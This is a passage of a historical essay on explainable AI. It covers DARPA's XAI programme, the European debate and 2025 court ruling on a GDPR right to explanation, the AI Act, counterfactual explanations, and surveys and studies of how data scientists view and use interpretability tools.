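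One of the Oregon State experiments shows how little an explanation may add. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Andrew Anderson and colleagues had 124 people without expertise in AI watch a program play a simple strategy game, then tested how well each person understood its decisions. One group saw no explanations, another saw saliency maps of the game screen, a third saw bars showing the kinds of reward the program expected from each possible move, and the last saw both the maps and the bars. Only the people who saw both understood the program significantly better than those who saw no explanation. With about thirty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from the maps or the bars alone, but a developer who had added just one of these displays would have had no good evidence that it helped.

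The Rutgers team worked with GE Healthcare on a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in medical images. The team's method explained each decision by choosing training examples, some with the condition and some without, that were most likely to teach a radiologist why the model had made it. Turek reports that radiologists in the user study predicted the model's answer more accurately than they diagnosed the condition. This is encouraging, because a doctor who can predict a model's answers may learn where it goes wrong. But prediction is only one of the steps the psychologists had separated, and the result does not show that the radiologists' own diagnoses improved.

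A tool from Carnegie Mellon had a more direct practical use, which was to help people find poisoned image classifiers. Attackers can poison a classifier during training so that it gives wrong answers whenever a particular pattern, called a trigger, appears in the picture. The tool let a person generate altered images, look for possible triggers in them and test each one. As of September 2020, a person using the tool found poisoned classifiers more reliably than automated systems did. The user was a security investigator looking for a fault, and so could use the explanation to answer a clear question.

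### Whether explanation can improve accuracy

Gunning and colleagues also found some evidence against the trade-off DARPA had started from. They suggest that training a system to produce explanations gives it extra information about the task, which can help it learn better features, though this may not hold in every case.

The programme's clearest figures come from a related technique called Guided Zoom, which researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere developed. It takes a classifier's leading guesses for an image and finds the part of the image that supports each one. It then compares that evidence with the evidence for the same class in the training data, and changes the answer if the match is poor. Turek gives its accuracy on three collections of images that are hard to tell apart:

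| Images | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

The gains are between 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points. They show that explanation methods can help a network correct itself, so explanation need not reduce accuracy. They are weaker evidence that people understand the network better, because Guided Zoom can achieve these gains without showing anyone an explanation.

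The retrospective finds no universal solution. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a patient, a colleague and a review board, and the retrospective describes systems that could adjust their explanations in this way as still far beyond the state of the art. It also reports that users trusted a Berkeley system for self-driving cars more when they could give it advice as well as receive explanations.

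### Did DARPA start the field?

Gunning and colleagues write that the programme "acted as a catalyst" for research on explainable AI, among the teams it funded and elsewhere. They ran the programme or worked on it, so the claim needs checking against other evidence.

The programme had substantial funding for an academic subject. At an event for applicants the day after the call, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, told them to expect between $800,000 and $2 million a year for each development team. Budget documents put the programme at $11.1 million in the 2017 fiscal year, and DARPA later listed $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. These amounts total about $73 million, excluding the programme's last months in fiscal 2021. The programme was a modest part of DARPA's work on AI, which included about 25 programmes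 in 2018, when the agency announced plans to spend $2 billion on the subject. Explainable AI's share of its budget project fell from a quarter in 2018 to a sixth in the 2020 request because the project's other programmes were growing faster.

The timing suggests that DARPA did not start the research. Its 2016 call cites Ribeiro's method, rule lists from 2015 and a 2014 technique for visualising the layers of a network. ICML had also held its first workshop on human interpretability before the call. The name was older too, as DARPA's reference list includes a 2006 paper called *Building explainable artificial intelligence systems*. Gunning and Aha themselves link the growth in research to the growing use of opaque models, and mention a run of workshops at the main AI conferences.

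DARPA nevertheless brought explainable AI to the attention of people outside the field. Eight days after the call, McGill University's *A new research trend* (2016) drew attention to the funding, with a question mark after "trend". In *DARPA Has Decided it Wants to Actually Understand A.I*, the journalist Brown called the programme a sharp departure for an agency that had put effectiveness first. Gunning collected fourteen headlines about explainable AI from April to November 2017, five of which named DARPA. He chose them for his own programme's slides, so the proportion means little, but the headlines show that reporters treated the agency as part of the story.

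The programme's products are harder to judge. In 2016 DARPA promised to finish with a software library that others could develop for military or commercial use. The public toolkit, XAITK, now collects code, papers and lessons from the teams, but its publication doesn't show that practitioners use it. The programme's firmest methodological lesson, that researchers must test explanations on people, did not spread far. MIT Lincoln Laboratory later reported that Ashley Suh and colleagues had surveyed the literature and found that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI had validated their methods with human participants.

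DARPA probably enlarged an already growing field and made the term "explainable AI" familiar. It is much less clear whether the programme changed how most researchers worked, or whether it led the scientists it funded to care about opacity. Many of them were already established in machine learning.

The retrospective also discusses public fears of AI. It says that in 2015 the press was full of speculation about superintelligence and an AI apocalypse, and that everyone wanted to know how to manage these mysterious systems. By 2021, it says, the apocalypse had faded "from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity". It offers no survey to support this, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year later. But the claim fits the programme's aim, which was to help analysts and operators use AI well. The programme could finish that work without taking a view on whether more capable systems might become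 dangerous.

### Defence funding and rules since the programme

The military had begun to ask for explanations in other programmes before this one ended. In its 2019 budget, DARPA requested $9 million for a new programme on AI in radio and electronic warfare, and wanted the resulting devices to explain their suggested actions in terms people could understand, "to the maximum extent possible". DARPA's *Enabling Human Control of Autonomous Partners* (2021) announced EDGE, a programme on interfaces for people who work alongside autonomous machines. The agency was concerned that people used to relying on a machine may be overwhelmed when it fails and they suddenly have to understand what is going on.

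A year later, the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing still listed the original research among relevant projects. Its report, DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), repeats the argument that machines that cannot explain themselves will be less effective. That same year, DARPA called for proposals for ANSR, a programme that combines machine learning with symbolic reasoning, the rule-based approach behind older systems like MYCIN. DARPA wanted systems that were "robust, assured, and, therefore, trustworthy". Trust was supposed to come from evidence that a system would behave correctly, which is closer to LeCun's position than to the premise of the explainable AI programme, although symbolic reasoning may also be easier for people to follow.

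The Department of Defense has set fairly general requirements for understanding AI. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for AI. Under the one on traceability, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed. A contractor could largely meet that standard with good documentation and training. Since 2012, well before DARPA's programme, the department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons had required interfaces that trained operators could readily understand. The January 2023 version added that relevant personnel should be able to explain the technologies and data behind such weapons, but it did not require inherently interpretable models or any particular method of explanation.

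## The European dispute over a right to explanation

While DARPA was paying researchers to build systems that could explain their decisions, lawyers and computer scientists in Europe were arguing over whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, would require such explanations. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers companies anywhere in the world that process the data of people in the EU. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its global revenue, whichever is greater.

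### What the regulation provides

The dispute concerns four articles and one passage of the preamble. In them, "controller" means the company or public body that decides how to use someone's data.

| Provision | What it gives people | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Notice of automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences | Yes |
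| Article 15 | The right to request the same information from the controller | Yes |
| Article 22 | The right not to be subject to a significant decision that a machine makes alone, with exceptions | Yes |
| Recital 71 | A list of safeguards that includes an explanation of the decision | No |

Article 22 covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. A controller may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents or a law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

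Article 22 does not mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but a recital only states the purpose of a law and helps judges interpret it. A rejected applicant could therefore clearly ask for a human to review the case, but it was much less clear that they could ask for the reasons for the automated decision.

### The scholarly dispute

The claim that the GDPR creates a right to explanation reached practitioners through their own conferences. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two Oxford researchers, presented it at the 2016 ICML workshop on interpretability, where Lipton criticised loose uses of the term "interpretability". Goodman and Flaxman warned in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* that the regulation could require a complete overhaul of widely used techniques and might prohibit many of the algorithms then used for credit, insurance,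 advertising and recommendations.

Goodman and Flaxman started from the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". They reasoned that an adequate explanation must at least tell people how the inputs relate to the prediction. A loan applicant should be able to learn which facts counted most, and whether belonging to a minority made a loan less likely. Such questions are easy to answer for linear models, but they asked what hope there was of explaining the weights of a complex neural network. Using Burrell's three sources of opacity, they argued that the GDPR's notice requirements partly address secrecy and its demand for plain language addresses technical illiteracy. The third source, the mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning, would affect which algorithms developers could choose.

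Goodman and Flaxman also wanted explanations because discrimination is hard to remove by other means. In one of their simulations, white and non-white applicants both have a 95% chance of repaying a loan, and a lender approves only applicants it can be confident have a chance above 90%. When non-white people make up less than 30% of the population, the lender has too little data about them to be confident, so it rejects them all. Deleting race from the data may not help, because other facts, such as an address, can reveal it. Goodman and Flaxman welcomed the new demands on their field, calling them "good problems to have".

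In 2017, Sandra Wachter, a lawyer at Oxford, and her colleagues Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, which distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a particular decision. A credit-scoring company can describe the types of data it uses before it scores anyone, but it can explain a person's low score only after producing it.

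According to Wachter and colleagues, the GDPR guarantees only a right to a general explanation, which they called a "right to be informed". The right to have a particular decision explained appears in Recital 71, which is not binding. An earlier draft had included that right, and they concluded that legislators had deliberately removed it. Even if the right existed, it would cover only fully automated decisions, so a company might avoid it by having an employee approve each result. They feared that the regulation would be "toothless" and recommended changes to strengthen it.

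The distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision matters most for opaque models. Suppose a lender publishes its whole model, which multiplies income in thousands of euros by 0.04 and accepts applicants who score at least 1.5. An applicant who earns €30,000 can calculate a score of 1.2 before applying, and so knows that the application will be refused and why. Wachter and colleagues accepted that this is possible with simple models that are fully disclosed. With a neural network, an applicant cannot work out the reason for the decision from a general description of the system.

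Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles thought both Oxford papers had neglected the most important words in the law. In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, they argued that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, whatever people call it. They said the information has to mean something to the person who receives it, who is probably not a programmer. Their practical test was whether the information lets people use their other rights. Someone who wants to contest a decision, for example, needs to understand it well enough to tell whether they have a case for discrimination.

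Selbst and Powles wanted courts to apply this test flexibly, because a fixed rule requiring every explanation to list the main factors might keep developers from using neural networks that they could usefully explain in another way. But Selbst and Powles did not think technical difficulty was an excuse, because people cannot lawfully use a technology for a purpose if it cannot provide what the law requires.

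In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Lilian Edwards, a law professor, and Michael Veale, then a doctoral student working on technology and public policy, asked whether the right would do people much good. They compared it to online consent, which often gives people no real control, and warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive explanations but no effective remedy. The right belongs to individuals, but algorithms often harm whole groups. A rejected loan applicant may receive an accurate explanation and still have no way to discover that the lender rejects most people from the same neighbourhood.

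Norvig had similarly said in 2017 that people could detect bias more reliably by looking at many decisions together. Edwards and Veale hoped that other parts of the GDPR would make this easier. The regulation requires controllers to assess the risks of some kinds of data processing in advance and to build data protection into their systems. Regulators and campaign groups could also review a whole system instead of leaving each person to challenge a single decision. In their follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Edwards and Veale examined newer explanation rights in French administrative law and a draft Council of Europe convention, and asked whether people needed a right to better decisions instead.

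The Open Rights Group's *Machine learning and the right to explanation in GDPR* summarises another objection, which Selbst developed with Solon Barocas. Besides being hard to inspect, a model can follow rules that make no intuitive sense even to someone who can read them. A loan applicant who learns that a lender counts some odd shopping habit against them has an explanation but still can't judge whether the rule is fair. Selbst and Barocas therefore wanted developers to document why they built the model as they did.

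Selbst and Powles disagreed with Wachter's group about what the GDPR's text meant, but both groups thought people should receive useful explanations. Edwards and Veale doubted the value of a right to explanation even where it applied.

### Whether the law made deep learning illegal

In late January 2018, four months before the GDPR took effect, Pedro Domingos brought the dispute to a much larger audience of practitioners. Domingos, a machine learning professor at the University of Washington who had written a popular book on the field, tweeted that the EU would require algorithms to explain their output, "making deep learning illegal". Synced's *Will New EU Regulations Starve Data-Hungry Deep Learning Models?* reports a heated debate in which some people accused him of misrepresenting the regulation.

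Eric Topol, an American cardiologist, joked that by the same reasoning human intelligence would be illegal too, since nobody can explain it. Hinton used a similar comparison later that year to argue against requiring companies to explain their systems. Thomas Dinsmore, who worked on data science products at the software company Cloudera, thought the effect on deep learning might be exaggerated. EU law had already included a form of the right for years, under a 1995 directive. Dinsmore also argued that a company could change the software that delivers a decision and its reasons without changing how its data scientists train models.

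In the KDnuggets article *Will GDPR Make Machine Learning Illegal?*, Wachter said that the GDPR did not oblige companies to explain individual decisions, though they could choose to, and that future court rulings might create a right to an explanation. The article also quotes Andrew Burt, who wrote that Britain's data protection regulator seemed to consider the right self-evident. KDnuggets concluded that the regulation was ambiguous.

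The article also warned that if a company explains enough decisions, people may work out the model's cutoff and game it. This matters more for fraud detection than for mortgages, where an applicant who raises their income to qualify has done what the lender wants.

Domingos's claim was wrong even on the reading most favourable to a right to explanation. The relevant provisions cover only significant decisions about individuals that a machine makes alone, which excluded most uses of deep learning at the time, such as machine translation. Even for the decisions they cover, the GDPR does not ban any type of model. A lender that could not give meaningful information about a neural network might have been unable to use it lawfully for automatic refusals, but that is a far narrower problem than the one Domingos claimed. He was also repeating a common belief; the University of Oxford's *Increasing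 Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making* describes a "persistent rumour" from 2016 among researchers, journalists and governments that the regulation would ban systems that could not fully explain their logic.

### Counterfactual explanations

By then, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) had proposed a way to give people useful reasons without revealing the model's internals, such as its weights. Their paper, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, describes explanations that tell a person what would have had to be different for the model to give another result. In their example, a lender tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

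The method reverses the usual direction of training. Instead of adjusting the model's weights to fit the data, the developer keeps the weights fixed and adjusts one person's data until the output changes. The calculation looks for altered data x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, x′ is the altered data, f is the trained model and y′ is the score the person wants. The first term is large when the altered data produces a score far from y′. The second, d(x, x′), measures how much the data has changed. λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. The developer starts with a small λ, solves for x′, then increases λ and solves again until the score is close enough to y′.

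The lender with the published formula makes a simple example. The score is 0.04 times income in thousands of euros, the applicant earns 30 and the target is 1.5. If d is just the change in income, the calculation gives these results:

| λ | Altered income (thousands of euros) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.00 | 1.200 |
| 100 | 34.38 | 1.375 |
| 1,000 | 37.19 | 1.488 |
| 10,000 | 37.47 | 1.499 |

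When λ is 10, the penalty for missing the target is smaller than the penalty for changing the income, so the income stays at 30. As λ grows, the altered income approaches 37.5, which gives a score of exactly 1.5. The lender can then tell the applicant, "With an income of €37,500 you would have been accepted." Dividing 1.5 by 0.04 gives the same answer here, but the search also works on a neural network, where no such shortcut exists.

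With several inputs, the developer has to decide how to compare a change in one with a change in another. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance between people's values and the middle value. A €1,000 change in income then counts for little if incomes vary widely. They add up the absolute changes instead of squaring them, because this tends to change only one or two inputs, and a short explanation is easier to follow.

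They tested the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and law school entrance exam scores. With a poorly chosen distance measure, the search produced absurd advice, such as a negative grade average for one student and a race value of 0.3 for another, although the data coded race only as 0 or 1. After they rescaled the inputs and restricted race to its two values, the results made sense. To reach an average prediction, one student needed an exam score of 34.0, while another needed a score of 33.5 and to be white.

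The second result shows how a counterfactual can expose a fault. The data recorded that student as black, and the explanation revealed that the network's prediction depended on race. A counterfactual might have exposed the pneumonia problem too. If the software had shown a doctor that a patient would have counted as high-risk without asthma, the doctor would probably have noticed the mistake. But if the search had found a smaller change in age or blood pressure, the software would have reported that instead, and the doctor would have learned nothing about asthma.

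Counterfactuals have an advantage over the captions that some DARPA teams generated because anyone with access to the model can check them. If the lender enters an income of €37,500 and the model rejects the applicant, the explanation is false. But a true counterfactual may be poor advice. The researchers also tried the method on a network that predicts diabetes, and one counterfactual gave the blood insulin level that would have changed a person's risk score. People cannot simply choose their insulin level, and changing it might also change the model's other inputs. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats the inputs as independent and does not use a model of cause and effect.

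One decision usually has many true counterfactuals, and the controller chooses which to give. A lender could mention income and leave out race. The researchers suggest giving people several counterfactuals for every automated decision, including favourable ones and those outside the GDPR's narrow limits. They argue that this would help people understand a decision, contest it or change their situation, and that companies would not have to reveal trade secrets. The approach also let practitioners keep their most complex models.

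### The Court of Justice ruling of 2025

The EU's highest court settled much of the legal argument in a case about a phone contract that cost €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated credit assessment, had found that she could not be relied on to pay. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. The data protection authority ordered the company to tell her, and it went to court, saying its method was a trade secret.

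In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the law by telling the customer only that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight. The ruling became final, but the company gave her nothing further. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused, saying the company had done enough. She sued again, and in 2022 a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

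In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The right covers both how the automated process works and the result it produced for the person concerned. The court relied heavily on the law's purpose, reasoning that people cannot properly contest a decision under Article 22 without understanding the reasons for it. It also used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15, although the recital is not binding by itself.

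The ruling is very close to the position of Selbst and Powles, including their practical test of whether people can use their other rights. It contradicts the view of Wachter's group that Article 15 covers only general information about the system. Loredan, in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, writes more cautiously that the judgment "arguably confirmed" the right. The ruling covers only automated decisions within Article 22, but in the SCHUFA case of December 2023 the same court had widened that group by holding that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

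The judges also ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", however complex its system is. Handing over a complex formula or listing every step of the calculation does not satisfy the law, because most people would not understand either. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. The counterfactual explanations that Wachter had proposed give much the same information, so the ruling supports them even though it went against Wachter's reading of the law.

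*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, explains that a company claiming trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court. The regulator or court then weighs the company's interests against the person's. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

The words "actually applied" may be the hardest part for practitioners to satisfy. Lipton had warned in 2016 that a post-hoc explanation may not reflect how the model reached its output, and a customer could now argue that such an explanation is unlawful. The court did not have to settle that question, and the case may not have involved an opaque model. An expert in Vienna had recommended disclosing the formula, the value the customer received for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value.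 Such a system sounds much like the scorecards Hoadley defended in 2001, and the obstacle to explaining it was the company's secrecy.

### The AI Act and its timetable

The EU has since added explanation duties in the AI Act, a separate law that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Apart from its outright bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and policing.

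Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use that output properly. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks. The article does not require inherently interpretable models. With good instructions, a bank's staff may be able to use a score correctly even if nobody can follow the network that produced it.

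Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to a clear explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision seriously affects that person in a way they consider harmful. The organisation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not fully automated, so a company cannot avoid it by having an employee sign off. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

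Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify digital rules. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment, employment and education among the areas affected. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that some other high-risk systems have until 2028. Article 13 is among the postponed duties.

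It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a German law firm's guide, says the general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the chapter that the EU largely postponed. A company could argue that nobody can use the right until those rules apply. In the meantime, the GDPR right that the court confirmed in 2025 is more certain.

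### Effects on views and paperwork

The GDPR had some influence on research. Edwards and Veale wrote in 2017 that computer scientists had developed explanation methods partly in response to it. The clearest example is the paper on counterfactuals, which names the GDPR in its title. But the GDPR cannot have started the interest in opacity. Caruana's pneumonia paper came out in 2015, the year before the EU adopted the GDPR, and ICML had already organised a workshop on interpretability when Goodman and Flaxman submitted their paper to that workshop.

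There is less evidence that the law changed anyone's mind about opacity. Goodman and Flaxman welcomed it, but they already wanted fairer and more transparent algorithms. Domingos treated the supposed requirement as a threat to deep learning, and Dinsmore answered that companies could comply without changing how they train models. A data scientist who complied this way would have given customers more information without becoming more worried about opaque models.

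Changes in paperwork and products are easier to find. In 2018 European regulators issued guidance that rubber-stamping a machine's decision does not count as human involvement, and that controllers should find simple ways to tell people the reasons for a decision. Casey (2018) argued in *The Next Chapter in the GDPR's "Right to Explanation" Debate* that regulators' new powers to investigate and fine companies mattered more than the scholars' readings of the GDPR's text. Casey predicted that audits and formal risk assessments would become standard for companies using machine learning, which would likely lead to more documentation.

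The University of Oxford reports that Google built counterfactuals into its What-If Tool, released in September 2018, and later into its cloud services. It says that IBM, Accenture, Vodafone South Africa and the drone insurer Flock also adopted the idea. The university wrote this account for a national assessment that helps decide its research funding, so it had good reason to emphasise its influence. Its examples also show more about which tools were available than about what customers received. For instance, the broadcaster Sky praised Google's tools for helping Sky's data scientists build models with confidence. Vodafone's South African service suggests that companies had commercial reasons to explain decisions even to customers outside Europe.

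The Austrian case is the best evidence that the law could have very little effect. A company in the credit business, where clients had long demanded readable models, lost in court and still did not explain one customer's score for more than five years. The Vienna court even thought the information the company provided made the customer look creditworthy, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. This was only one company, but the case shows how long a firm could hold out against a determined customer with a final judgment in her favour. The older directive had given people a similar right since 1995, but practitioners gave it little attention until the GDPR attached large fines.

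This evidence suggests that the law influenced research topics and compliance work more than it changed practitioners' attitudes. A direct test would compare practitioners in Europe with those elsewhere. A 2018 poll of data scientists in Europe and North America did this, but the comparison is imperfect because many American companies also had to comply with the GDPR.

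## What working data scientists said and did about black boxes

The news site KDnuggets asked readers how often in 2018 it had been important for humans to be able to understand the models they built. *How Important is that Machine Learning Model be Understandable?* reports that about 37% of more than 500 voters answered "always", 48% "frequently" and 2% "never". The combined share for "always" and "frequently" was 81.9% in Europe, where the GDPR might have made practitioners more concerned about opacity, compared with 88.5% in the United States and Canada and 81.0% in Asia.

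KDnuggets was surprised that Europe did not come first. North America's figure was 6.6 percentage points higher than Europe's, but the two figures came from roughly 180 and 170 votes. Even if the site had picked its voters at random, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven points. The poll is therefore no evidence that the GDPR raised concern in Europe, and only weak evidence that North Americans cared more.

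### What a self-selected poll can show

Readers chose whether to vote, so the voters were not a random sample. If only half of all practitioners often needed understandable models, but they were five times as likely as the others to vote, they would cast five of every six votes, and the poll would show 83% instead of 50%. These numbers are invented, but nobody knows the real ones, and collecting more votes in the same way would not correct the error.

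More than 400 people expressed the view in the poll. The results can also suggest differences between groups, if people in each group took part for the same reasons. Students, for example, were the only group in which fewer than 80% chose "always" or "frequently", perhaps because nobody depends on their models. The poll can't show why the other groups needed understandable models.

### The Kaggle survey

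Kaggle (2018), a company that hosts machine learning competitions, ran a much larger survey. In one week of October 2018, it collected usable responses from 23,859 people in 147 countries. Kaggle asked whether they considered machine learning models to be black boxes whose outputs are difficult or impossible to explain. About 10% were confident that they could explain the outputs of most or all models, and another 48% that they could explain many. About 35% called models black boxes, but most of these thought that experts could explain them.

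Only 13,369 of the 23,859 respondents, or 56%, answered this question, according to Kaggle's count for each question. The percentages must refer to that smaller group, because the three answers add up to 93%, which would be more than 22,000 people in the full sample. About 4,700 people therefore called models black boxes. Kaggle did not ask the question of anyone who had said they had no opinion on the importance of explaining outputs, and many others had probably quit the survey by then, since this was question 48 of 50. Those who remained were presumably more interested in the subject than those who had quit.

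The question also combined how explainable models are with how confident respondents were in their own ability to explain them. Someone who could explain a linear model but not a neural network might reasonably have said either that they could explain many models or that models are black boxes.

Other answers in the survey suggest a gap between what respondents valued and what they did. Almost 90% thought it important to be able to explain a model's outputs, close to the 85% in the KDnuggets poll. Yet about 60% explored what their models had learned in fewer than half of their projects, and 12% never did. These answers may be consistent, since a person can think explanations matter for loans but see no need for them in a model that sorts personal photos.

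The most popular way of explaining a model was to plot its predictions against the actual results, followed by ranking its inputs by importance. Such a plot shows how accurate a model is and where it goes wrong, but not how it reaches its outputs. It would have looked fine for the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk. Many people who said they could explain their models may have meant that they had tested them, which LeCun had recommended in place of explanation.

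The sample also leaned towards beginners. About 60% of respondents were under 30, and two thirds of those with jobs had used machine learning for less than three years. Most respondents came through the company's own mailing list, forums and social media, and its competitions reward accurate prediction. The survey may therefore understate concern among experienced practitioners in banks and hospitals. The KDnuggets poll was only about understandable models, so it probably overstates concern in general.

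### How data scientists used explanation tools

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked six data scientists at a large technology company what commonly went wrong in their projects. They built six of these problems into an exercise that used 1994 US census records, and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They then watched eleven of the company's data scientists examine the results. Six had an additive model, the readable type that Caruana, one of the study's authors, had long promoted. The other five had a black box and SHAP, a popular software package that produces feature attributions.

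For one of the problems, the researchers replaced the real ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do when ages are missing. In the altered data, being exactly 38 was a sign of a high income, and the model's charts showed a spike at that age. Only four of the eleven participants questioned the spike.

| Problem | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|
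| Data from 1994 may not suit present-day use | 10 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in as 38 | 4 |
| Two inputs contain the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Several names for the same kind of employer | 1 |

On average, participants noticed fewer than three of the six problems, although Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Several trusted the tools because they were publicly available and widely used.

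The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two tools and to either genuine or manipulated charts. For the manipulated charts, they rearranged the input names so that the inputs with the least influence on the model appeared to have the most.

People who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they were using the additive model. But they considered the explanations just as reasonable as the other group did, and they were about as willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, roughly two thirds of respondents thought the model was more ready for deployment than not. When Kaur and colleagues asked what the scores on the charts represented, between 2% and 6% gave an accurate description, depending on the chart, and about half showed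 no understanding.

More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. But one person with two months' experience worried about the spike at ages in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience found no warning signs in manipulated charts. Some of those who favoured deployment had relied on the performance figures instead of the charts, but those figures came from a test on the same altered data, so they could not have exposed the false ages.

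The participants had no stake in the model and might have been more careful with one that their own employer was about to release. The survey group could not explore the data themselves, and the study covered only two tools and one simple data set. Even so, it casts doubt on the confidence that respondents had reported to Kaggle, since people can misread a chart and still feel sure that they understand the model.

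### Interpretability as negotiation between colleagues

Data scientists rarely decide alone whether they understand a model well enough. Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, in fields including banking, health care, transport and social media, for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020). They identified three roles. Model builders design and test the model. Model breakers, such as doctors, business analysts, product managers and auditors, use their knowledge of the subject or the law to look for faults in it. Model consumers, such as loan officers, use its outputs. One person can have more than one role.

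Discussions about a model often began before it was built. At some companies, particularly in heavily regulated industries, builders and auditors wrote a document together that explained each input and why using it would not break the law. The discussions continued for other reasons after the model went into service. At one bank, sales representatives wanted to know why a model had refused a loan so that they could find a way to get the loan approved.

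Interpretability could also give builders more freedom to use complex models. A data scientist in finance told Hong and colleagues about spending years supplying internal auditors with charts and other information. As the auditors came to trust this work, they placed fewer restrictions on the types of model the team could use. Other interviewees thought that an explanation sometimes reassured people whatever it contained. Two decades earlier, Breiman's portfolio manager had similarly found that showing clients simple trees kept them happy.

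Many of the builders were themselves uneasy about black boxes. One who worked on a model for intensive care doubted that doctors would use a system whose predictions could not be explained. This team had asked doctors, which Lipton had complained that researchers making such claims did not do. The doctors named five things they always looked at and wanted to see those, not a ranking of 200 inputs. Another interviewee, frustrated by how much people demanded of models, argued, as Norvig and Hinton did, that human explanations are unreliable too.

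The interviewees were not very satisfied with the available tools. Several had tried SHAP or LIME, the technique that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, and were generally uneasy about them. One data scientist in finance called LIME "highly volatile" because its explanations changed greatly between runs. Builders relied heavily on test cases, checking that the model gave sensible answers for examples chosen with experts' help.

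Hong and colleagues found their interviewees through acquaintances and looked for people who had dealt with interpretability or had to communicate their results to others, so the interviews can't show how common such unease was. They do show that practitioners in these companies had practical reasons to want explanations, such as satisfying auditors or persuading colleagues. Practitioners could want explanations for these reasons without believing that opaque models are dangerous in general.

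### Who received the explanations

Public arguments for explainable models were largely about the people whom models affect, such as patients and rejected borrowers. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations to find out who actually received explanations. About 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used such tools.

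Most of the explanations went to the engineers who had built the models, and engineers used them mainly to find faults. The paper lists eight examples of explanations in use:

| Who received the explanation | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Machine learning engineers | Distributed cash, detected smiles, analysed sentiment, assessed access to Medicare, detected objects |
| Loan officers | Predicted loan repayment |
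| Risk analysts | Assessed insurance risk |
| Content moderators | Detected malicious reviews |

None of the eight went to a borrower, patient or other member of the public. In the Medicare example, the organisation gave counterfactual explanations to its engineers, although Wachter and colleagues had designed them for the people affected by decisions.

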